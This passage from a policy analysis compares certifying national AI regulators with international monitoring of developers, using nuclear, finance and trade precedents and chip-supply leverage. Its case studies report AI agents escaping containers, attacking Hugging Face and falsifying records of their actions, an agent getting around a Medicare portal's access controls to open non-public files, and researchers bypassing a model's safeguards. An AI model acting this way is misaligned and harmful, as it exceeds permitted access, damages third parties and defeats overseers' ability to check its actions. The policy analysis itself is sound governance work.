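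China and the European Union did not need an international body's permission, because each controls its own airspace. A government could block sales of a foreign AI model about as quickly. But blocking sales does not stop a developer from training the model at home, or an AI agent from attacking computers over the internet. The case is therefore better evidence for letting importing countries act on their own, which the IAIO's trade rules could allow, than for either kind of international body.

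### Iran's nuclear file from 2002 to 2006

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. IAEA officials first visited Natanz in February 2003. By November 2003, the agency had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. Its board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and voted in February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council. The council imposed its first sanctions that December, four years and four months after the exposure.

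Confirmation took about 15 months, which is slow but understandable for a secret programme in an uncooperative country. The decision to refer Iran to the council took another 27 months, a delay that was partly deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended much of its enrichment work for a time in return, and many board members thought a referral would end the talks. Referral can be quick, as it was for North Korea in 1993.

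Iran's case is weaker evidence for domestic regulators than it looks, because the violator was the Iranian state itself, and no Iranian regulator would have stopped the programme in a week. It is fairer to compare the case with the time a certifying body would need to act against a country that had stopped enforcing its rules. The four years estimated above for the IAIO is about as long as Iran's case took to reach sanctions.

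### New finance rules after 11 September 2001

Trager wants an AI standards body to update its rules as quickly as the FATF did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FATF held an extraordinary meeting in Washington and adopted eight recommendations against terrorist financing on 30 October, seven weeks after the attacks. It could act that quickly because its standards are not treaties.

This speed would be valuable for AI, where a new kind of incident may reveal a gap in the standards. But the FATF's rules could not stop violations by themselves. Countries still had to make terrorist financing a crime and give their authorities power to freeze assets. The FATF asked its members to comply by June 2002, but many countries took years longer.

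The Security Council acted even faster after the September 11 attacks. On 28 September 2001, 17 days later, it unanimously ordered every UN member to criminalise terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' funds. The council can act within weeks when its permanent members agree, and it was slow over Iran mostly because they disagreed. They would probably also disagree over a serious violation by an American or Chinese developer, since both countries have a veto.

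### The American order of June 2026

The fastest government action against an AI model so far came from the developer's home state. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was open only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about this, and the government's order followed after a 24-hour scramble.

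The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not require a general shutdown. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

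The decision and the remedy were extremely quick, but the government did much less to confirm the danger first. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre also found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

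Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If the danger was as limited as Anthropic claims, the government could have required this filter while the models stayed available. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a problem the company fixed in under three weeks.

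A home government that can act without a vote can also act quickly for reasons other than safety. The order was an export control, and the government did not find that Anthropic had broken a safety rule. The letter restricted foreigners but not Americans, who could have misused the same technique. Rasser doubts that export law covers a foreigner who uses a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June. Rasser also notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used, so some people would see the order as retaliation.

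Rasser proposes an American review agency that would normally examine a model for 30 days before release. For an acute threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse without independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring. This process would add at most a few days compared with what happened in June, and the government would have to check the evidence before withdrawing a model.

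An IAIO would have had no part in the events of June, but it could have made a procedure like Rasser's a condition of certification. The United States would then have needed a safety finding and a narrower remedy. An international licensing body could have suspended Fable for all users without checking anyone's nationality, but it probably would not have acted within three days of the release. It might have been right not to suspend the model at all, given the evidence Anthropic published.

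### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Trager writes that about 1,200 agents had escaped from their containers and had found a way to falsify records of their actions. That would make it harder to confirm what happened from the logs.

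OpenAI then paused training on its new models, as did Anthropic, which disclosed incidents of its own that month. Both companies largely resumed training after strengthening their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. The United States had no licensing authority to decide whether the new safeguards were good enough.

Neither governance model would probably have stopped a three-day attack that the developer had not noticed. A domestic regulator would have depended on reports from OpenAI or Hugging Face. An international chip register would not have helped, because the agents began in an evaluation that OpenAI had set up. Resident inspectors watching the logs live might have seen something strange, but they would have had to recognise it within hours, before the agents changed the records.

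The models would have made more difference after 20 July. Under certification, an American regulator could have kept the training paused until it had tested the safeguards, though the government might have pressed it to let a leading American company resume. Other countries would have had to trust the regulator's judgment. An international licensing body could have insisted on its own tests, which would probably have taken longer, but a longer pause does not prolong the exposure if the agents are already offline. Delay is much less of a problem when work needs the authority's approval to restart than when the danger continues until the authority intervenes.

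### The Australian health portal

The breach in Australia happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became known later. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the controls, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The government's systems did not detect the breach.

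OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review of its agents' activity that it had begun partly because of Hugging Face. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The notice was an email to a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia reported the breach to the national cyber security centre five days later, and the prime minister's office heard about it the following weekend. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also showed delays within the government.

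Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' contacts with three other official websites appeared entirely normal. But if an agent had stolen patient records or left itself a way back in, nobody in Australia would have known for the same 84 days.

Most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach sometime in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to notice it and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. A faster decision would not have shortened the first period, because nobody knew about the breach yet.

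Under certification, the common standard could require developers to report serious incidents to their domestic regulator within, say, three days of discovering them, and the regulator to warn the affected country immediately. Australia would then have learned of the breach between one and about five weeks sooner, but still at least six weeks after it happened. The rule would also have needed to define a serious incident broadly enough to include one that exposed only statistics and file names. Otherwise, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

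A firm-level body that only collected reports would also have had to wait for OpenAI. A body with access to the logs could have searched them in June for agents that kept going after a website refused them, and might have found the breach weeks before OpenAI did. That would require automated searches of an enormous number of records, most of them harmless, and would expose much more of the company's work.

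Governments can speed up warnings before either model is in place. The leaders who signed the September call, including Albanese, also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to Biometric Update. Each government could start by naming an office that receives such reports at any hour, so that a warning does not end up in a public mailbox. But the United States, where OpenAI is based, did not sign the call.

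## What happens when a powerful country breaks the rules?

No other country could make the United States sign that call, and none could easily force it to regulate OpenAI. China is just as hard to compel. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the two countries host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, while all other countries together released 13. An international body's success therefore depends mainly on these two governments, whether it certifies countries or monitors firms.

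The United States and China have both rejected international rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal rejected China's broadest claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling. Great powers also keep many agreements that nobody could force them to keep, because they benefit from them, but compliance is harder to secure when one of them would rather break a rule.

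### Would losing markets be enough?

Under certification, the main penalty is exclusion from the members' markets. Suppose country A is a great power and its regulator has stopped checking its developers. The country earns 100 a year from AI exports, half of it from members, and gains 20 a year from lax rules.

If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the members will exclude it, its expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15. That is less than the 20 it gains, so it leaves the regulator as it is. If A thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 25, so it repairs the regulator. The break-even point is 40 per cent, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

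| Change to the example | Chance of exclusion at which A breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Members buy only 30 of the 100 | 67% |
| A loses only 60 per cent of the value of each lost sale, because its firms' costs also fall | 67% |
| Both of these changes | Even certain exclusion is not enough |
| Lax rules are worth 60 to A | Even certain exclusion is not enough |

The last row probably comes closest to how Washington and Beijing think. A government that expects AI to determine which country has the stronger military will care far more about keeping its developers unrestricted than about their export earnings.

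Trade pressure has worked on the United States when it had less at stake. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, including products from politically important states. Bush lifted the tariffs that December, though he said they had served their purpose. The United States gave up less after Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies. It kept most of the subsidies and agreed in 2010 to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year to hold off retaliation.

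### What importers would lose

Excluding A would also hurt the members, because they would lose access to its models. Suppose they spend 50 a year on A's AI and get work worth 80 from it, a net benefit of 30. The best models from certified countries would give them a net benefit of only 15, so they would lose 15 a year by excluding A. They think exclusion has a 50% chance of making A fix its regulator, which would prevent 24 a year in harm to them. The expected gain from exclusion is therefore 12 a year, less than the 15 they would lose, so they keep buying. A can predict this, so it has little reason to fear exclusion.

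If the alternative models were good enough to give the members a net benefit of 22, the members would lose only 8 by excluding the country, so they would exclude it. The threat of exclusion against a leading country is therefore weakest when its models are furthest ahead, which may also be when other countries most want its developers under control.

In June 2026, the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and allied countries lost access to the model too. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the American export controls as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public may use and which they reserve for approved customers. If a country threatens to stop buying American AI, the United States may cut off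 its supply first.

The United States and China have little access to each other's frontier AI markets left to cut off. China has approved no American models for use, and American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users, although many Chinese researchers reach the models through foreign proxies. Trade in the other direction is larger. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity among the American companies that use Chinese models, and cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But anyone can download those models and run them without paying the developer, so a ban might hurt American users more than the Chinese firms it was meant to punish.

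Importers may also face retaliation outside AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. It proposes that middle powers such as Japan, India, Canada and the EU's members form a club to share the cost of developing their own advanced AI. They would then lose less by excluding a country that breaks the rules, as in the example. Leicht doubts half-measures and thinks a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, where even large firms are struggling.

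### Which treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether enforcement makes agreements work. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that, over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

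*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on other subjects mostly did not. Of the treaty design choices it compared, only enforcement mechanisms looked able to make those other treaties more effective. The paper therefore recommends enforcement mechanisms to policymakers, including for environmental agreements.

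Trager and colleagues read the study as support for trade penalties, but an AI safety agreement backed by trade penalties would not be a trade treaty. Countries that sign a trade treaty usually profit from the trade, which gives them a reason to keep the treaty that they would not have with a safety agreement. The result on enforcement mechanisms is more relevant to the IAIO but more tentative. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and less through long-term legal processes. That favours starting early with whichever countries are willing, even if the penalties are weak at first.

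The study has limits as a guide to AI. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to evaluate those with good data. The results are averages over many countries, most of them much easier to pressure than the United States or China. They can therefore show that enforcement tends to help, but not that it would sway a great power on an issue it considers vital. The study is also about treaties, and the body that Trager proposed in December 2026 would not rest on one.

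### What trade law permits

A country that excluded American or Chinese AI would probably have to defend itself under WTO rules. The appendix to the 2023 report by Trager and colleagues relies on the exceptions for life and health and on a security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. The security exception lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The agreements on services and intellectual property have similar clauses.

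The clause covers only certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations", although its wording seems to leave everything to the government that uses it. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. A government that banned uncertified AI might therefore have to show more than a general worry about safety. An attack by another country's AI agents would make its case much stronger.

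The appendix adds two arguments. Trade exceptions can arguably cover how a firm made a product as well as the product itself, which matters because a model trained without safety checks may look just like one trained with them. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which an IAIO could write. However, that agreement defines an international body as one open to all WTO members, so an IAIO limited to its founding members might not qualify.

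In practice, the law may do little to restrain either side. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The body now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the case by appealing. Members of the IAIO could exclude a great power with little fear of a binding judgment. But the great power could also respond with tariffs and call them a security measure, and a small country would have no court to turn to. The European threat over steel in 2003 followed a ruling by this same appeals body.

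GATT also lets governments restrict trade to carry out their UN Charter obligations for maintaining peace and security, so if the Security Council could pass a resolution requiring sanctions, that would settle the legal question.

### Refused entry and the veto

Direct monitoring has the same problem, because a state can refuse to let the inspectors in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. If a poor and isolated country could do that, the United States or China could do it more easily.

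A refusal is evidence that A is cheating, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that, before asking for a visit, the other members think there is a 20 per cent chance that A is hiding a forbidden training run. Suppose also that a cheating country would refuse 90 per cent of the time, and an honest one 30 per cent of the time, to protect its secrets. After a refusal, the chance that A is cheating is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. That is more than double the original estimate, but A is still more likely to be honest than not. Many governments would hesitate to give up the best AI models on those odds.

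If inspectors find a violation, an agency built like the IAEA would depend on the Security Council to impose sanctions. Sanctions need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions, so the United States or China could veto sanctions over a violation by one of its own developers.

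A permanent member can also use its veto to end the monitoring. A UN panel of experts had reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea since 2009, including suspected arms deals with Russia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its work ended a month later. If an AI inspectorate needed the council to renew its mandate, a permanent member could veto the renewal after the first finding against that member. A separate treaty with its own budget would be safer, although it could not stop a great power from leaving.

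Since 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of each veto. The country that cast the veto can explain itself there, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto.

### When evidence is enough

Inspectors can still give other countries evidence to act on without the council. In the example, the 30 per cent chance of exclusion could combine a 50 per cent chance that the members believe A is cheating with a 60 per cent chance that they act if they believe it. Good inspection evidence might raise the chance that they believe it to 90 per cent. The chance of exclusion then becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent, A's expected loss rises from 15 to 27, and A complies. But if the members depend so heavily on A's models that they would act only 20 per cent of the time, the chance of exclusion is 18 per cent even with the same evidence, and A's expected loss is 9. Better evidence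 therefore helps when other countries are unsure what happened, but helps much less when they already know and depend on A too heavily to respond.

The response to chemical weapons in Syria shows how much evidence of a violation can achieve. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. No single country could veto this penalty, but it was mild and came four years after the attack.

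A government should respond to evidence faster when it did not know what its developer was doing. If inspectors showed the US government that an American company had hidden a training run from American officials too, the government would have its own reasons to stop the run. Publishing the evidence can also prompt domestic customers, courts and opposition politicians to act. Monitoring has an advantage over certification here, because a named company and a dated training run are easier to investigate than a certifier's general verdict on a regulator.

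A less encouraging case came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Within days, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The American government chose self-regulation despite having evidence about its own systems.

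### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China and that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Business Day quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown, and said of its promises that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". AI Frontiers' proposal for resident inspectors would address the verification problem, but it would require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors in return.

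China's official position is more supportive of international rules. Its foreign ministry responded to Trump by warning that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists Chinese initiatives from 2023, 2024 and 2025 that present the country as a provider of AI governance for the world, especially developing countries, but acknowledges that this may have been more performance than substance. None of the initiatives has led China to let outsiders assess its regulator or inspect its developers, so China has given up little so far by supporting global governance.

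Both governments do sign statements that carry no obligations. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, agreed a consensus statement favouring pro-innovation policy and workforce development, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Joining a body that could publicly find them non-compliant would be a much larger step.

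Trager nevertheless expects China and the United States to join his proposed standards body, particularly if their trading partners do. He points to the FATF, which grew from 16 members to 40 and now includes every major financial centre. A former FATF evaluator, writing in Fortune (2026), attributes the FATF's influence to a coalition "wide enough to make evasion costly".

But the United States helped to found the FATF, and banks obey its standards partly because they fear losing access to dollars. In AI, the other members would have to penalize the United States without its help. Trager's prediction seems more plausible for China, which wants a larger role in setting international rules, than for the American administration of late 2026. It could become plausible for both after a change of government or a serious accident. American companies might also ask Washington to join if they were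 losing sales abroad, much as steel users and exporters pressed Bush to lift his steel tariffs in 2003.

### Pooling the markets of middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries pool their markets without waiting for the United States. According to PYMNTS, these countries would include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. They would require tests and audits of the AI models sold in their markets, share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on common red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

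The named economies produce well over a quarter of the world's output, somewhat more than the United States does, and few developers would want to lose that market. Because the condition applies to companies, an American company could submit its model to a Japanese or European audit even while Washington refused any international certificate. This may work better than certifying the country when a great power will not cooperate.

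The home government could still forbid its companies, on security grounds, to show their models to foreign auditors, or threaten tariffs against the countries that demanded audits. The pool's members also have different interests. India may care most about cheap access, the EU already has its own AI law, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. If the United States offered one of them a tariff exemption or early access to a new model, the others would have to decide whether to continue without that member.

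Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, thinks middle powers cannot enforce a pause. He proposes that they draft and promote limits that each great power has its own reasons to accept, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis hotline. This plan is safer, but it covers military dangers better than it covers a developer that skips safety tests. Middle powers are still working out their strategy. In October 2026, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) was offering about $10 million for projects on topics including how these countries could build and use leverage.

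### The chip supply chain

Several middle powers have a stronger tool than access to their markets, because the leading developers cannot get advanced chips without these countries. Trager names equipment, optics, memory and materials that they could withhold. Taiwan also makes most of the finished AI chips.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon developers would notice | Main cost to the country |
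|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, the only ones of their kind | Years for new machines, sooner if ASML stopped servicing old ones | Lost sales for its most valuable company, and retaliation |
| Germany | Zeiss's optics, without which ASML cannot build its best machines | Years | Harm to a Dutch partner before any AI developer |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and other chipmaking materials | Months, once stocks ran out | Lost customers, and strain on its alliance with the United States |
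| South Korea | High-speed memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Months | Damage to its largest export industry, and to the same alliance |
| Taiwan | AI chips made by TSMC | Weeks or months | Its largest customers, and American support against China |

None of these measures would switch off chips that developers already have. Withholding lithography machines would limit models trained several years from now, but it wouldn't stop a training run that ends next month. Withholding memory and finished chips would have a quicker effect, but the countries that supply them depend most on the United States for their defence.

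Exporters have already used some of their leverage over China. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, and American controls already bar sales of the best AI chips. Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. He concludes that capability moved instead of disappearing. A phone chip is weak evidence about large training clusters, and the controls may well have slowed China down. But because exporters cannot threaten to withhold what they already refuse to sell, they would have to offer to lift some controls in return for compliance, which needs American consent.

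Other countries have not used most of their leverage over the United States, and using it would be very expensive. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. ASML's machines contain light sources made in San Diego, so the US government could stop ASML's production in the Netherlands almost as easily as the Dutch government could stop deliveries. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that separating the American and Chinese chip industries would hurt companies in the United States and in friendly places, especially Taiwan. An embargo on American developers would more directly hurt many of the same companies.

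A country that controls a scarce input can still get the United States to change its policy. In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that go into magnets, cars and weapons. Three weeks later the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But the Netherlands or Taiwan, unlike China, could not withstand American retaliation alone.

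A great power can retaliate quickly, as the Dutch government found in its dispute with China over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. On 30 September 2025 the government took powers over the company because it feared that the owner was moving know-how and production abroad. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in Chinese factories, and carmakers on several continents ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow exports again. The dispute involved only one company, and the chips were cheap and simple.

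Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea needed. South Korean firms found other suppliers and developed their own sources, and Japanese producers lost sales they did not fully recover. A country that withheld chips or machines over AI safety would give the United States and China the same reason to build replacements. The threat to withhold them is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out, and it is useful only if several supplier countries have already agreed to share the losses.

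## Can the two models be combined?

If several supplier countries agreed to act together, they would have to tell the United States and China what to do to keep receiving chips and machines. They could demand certification of the regulators, inspections of the developers, or both. The two checks are compatible, since the IAEA already starts from a country's own accounts and then takes its own measurements. The main combinations differ in which developers the international body would check and when.

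| Combination | Who checks the countries | Who checks the developers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring on request | The international body | Domestic regulators, or the international body if a state asks it to | A state that protects its developers will not ask |
| Direct supervision of the largest developers | The international body | The international body for the largest few, domestic regulators for the rest | It needs the consent of the United States and China |
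| Joint inspection | The international body, partly from what its inspectors see | National and international inspectors together | Either side may be able to block a finding |
| Inspections after a trigger | The international body, from the start | Domestic regulators at first, international inspectors later | Somebody has to establish that the trigger has occurred |

### Monitoring at a state's request

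The 2023 proposal already includes one way to combine the models. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO, besides certifying countries, could monitor firms for states that want this service. Developing states could then join cheaply, because many of them would share one group of specialists.

Suppose fifteen countries each have one large data centre, and checking it properly takes a team of eight, including experts in chips and network security. Fifteen separate teams would need 120 people. If three weeks a year at each site were enough, a single team of eight could visit all fifteen in 45 weeks. Each country would still need a few officials of its own to issue orders and penalties.

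In the invented case, country B is a natural customer for the service, because it hosts the data centre but has no frontier developer. IAIO staff would read the job records there, find the true size of the training run, and could tell B's regulator immediately. But the service would not fix the problem in A, where the regulator had stopped reading the reports it received.

Shipping has long used this kind of delegation. Many flag states authorise classification societies, private organisations with surveyors around the world, to inspect their ships and issue certificates. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a tanker under the Maltese flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. An Italian society, RINA, had certified the ship, and French courts later convicted RINA along with the oil company Total and others. Shipowners pay these societies and can switch between them, which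 gives the societies a reason to be lenient.

An IAIO funded by its members would avoid that conflict but would have another, because it would be certifying countries partly on the quality of its own staff's monitoring. It could assign monitoring and certification to separate departments, or let outsiders assess the countries that use its monitoring service.

A government can also end the monitoring when the findings become awkward. The agreement could discourage this by treating it as grounds for an immediate reassessment. Even so, monitoring on request helps a state that lacks the skill to regulate much more than one that doesn't want to.

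### Direct supervision of the largest developers

The international body could also certify most countries' regulators while supervising a few developers itself, just as the ECB directly supervises the largest euro-area banks. Belfield's proposal would also combine certifying countries with monitoring firms.

This applies the closest checks to the most capable models. It would also give the body's staff direct experience of frontier AI, so they could judge a national regulator better than assessors who had only read other people's files.

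The body would need a rule for choosing the developers, and a fixed compute threshold would soon become outdated as algorithms improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match today's frontier in two years with a ninth of the computation, staying well below the threshold. The body could lower the threshold regularly, but its list of developers would grow. It would also need the ECB's power to take over supervision of a smaller firm when it considers this necessary.

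Consent is a bigger problem because nearly all the developers on the list would be American or Chinese, so two governments would make almost all the concessions. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country was against any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This combination is probably the best match for the risk, but it is the hardest to get those governments to accept.

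### Joint inspection

A team of national and international inspectors could divide the work by what each side can safely see. The national inspectors have legal powers over the developer and could read its most sensitive code. The international inspectors could choose which training runs to examine, watch the tests, and leave with only the results.

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants in a similar way. In 1991, after years of rivalry in which neither accepted full international safeguards, they set up a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina. The IAEA coordinates its visits with the agency but draws its own conclusions.

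The arrangement has survived a dispute about secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying their design was a commercial secret. After months of talks, Brazil let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and valves, but not the centrifuges. This is encouraging for AI, though Argentina and Brazil wanted to end their nuclear rivalry, while the United States and China are still trying to win the AI race.

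The team's voting rule strongly affects how likely it is to report a violation. Suppose a national inspector would report a real violation 60 per cent of the time and an international inspector 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If both must sign the report, the chance of a finding is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent, lower than if the international inspector worked alone. If either can report alone, the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96 per cent.

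Requiring two signatures is safer for approving a training run than for reporting a violation. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run before it starts, so a disagreement stops the training. If reporting a violation also required both signatures, a disagreement would let the training continue. A joint inspectorate could therefore require two signatures for approvals and one for violations. A national inspector could still warn the developer before a visit, so the international side would also have to choose some sites at short notice.

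### Inspections after a trigger

States could instead begin with certification and agree that inspections will follow if a specified event occurs. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a gradual version of this. An international body would first help countries write safety rules and eventually audit them. The rules would cover model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (warning signs that call for a response). Over time, the body could adopt ways to verify that countries enforce the rules, and members could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. Fortune (2024) reported that a group of scientists wanted a similar sequence, with national AI authorities first and a new international body in the long term.

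A trigger ties the second stage to an event instead of leaving it to later negotiations. That makes the first stage easier to accept, because inspections don't begin as soon as countries sign. But governments would have to choose the trigger carefully.

- A compute threshold is easy to check against data-centre records, but it says little about what the model can do.
- A capability threshold, such as a test result showing that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, is closer to the danger. The developer usually runs the test first, though, and has a reason not to test very hard.
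- A serious incident is difficult to ignore, but some of the harm has already happened by then.

An incident trigger also needs a definition that countries share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's frontier AI law with the EU's AI Act, which found that the two differ even in their categories of harm. The comparison also found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, so ten minor escapes by the same model might never count as one serious incident. It found no duty to report near misses either.

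If the definition is broad, however, the trigger has already occurred. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs. Inspections would therefore begin as soon as the agreement took effect, and states would not believe the promise of a gentle start.

Members would probably argue about whether a powerful country had crossed the line, as the IAEA's board did for years over Iran. An automatic rule would help, such as one that starts inspections 14 days after a confirmed test result unless three-quarters of the members vote against them. Unlike challenge inspections for chemical weapons, these inspections would not require one state to accuse another.

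The body would also have to hire its inspectors before it needed them. If it started recruiting after the trigger and recruiting took a year, a developer could finish four 90-day training runs in that time. The inspectors could practice by monitoring firms on request while they waited.

### How capable are national regulators?

Every combination leaves domestic authorities much of the work, including most of the enforcement. Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what those authorities can currently require. They studied twenty jurisdictions (including the EU as a whole) that influence how others use and regulate AI but have no frontier developer. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with too little computation to pass the study's threshold.

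The researchers read the legal texts clause by clause, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed.

| Finding | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Some provision in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 jurisdictions |
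| Some provision in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are binding law | 22 per cent |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |

A certifier that looked only at the first row would be far too optimistic. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body could test models but had no power to act on the results.

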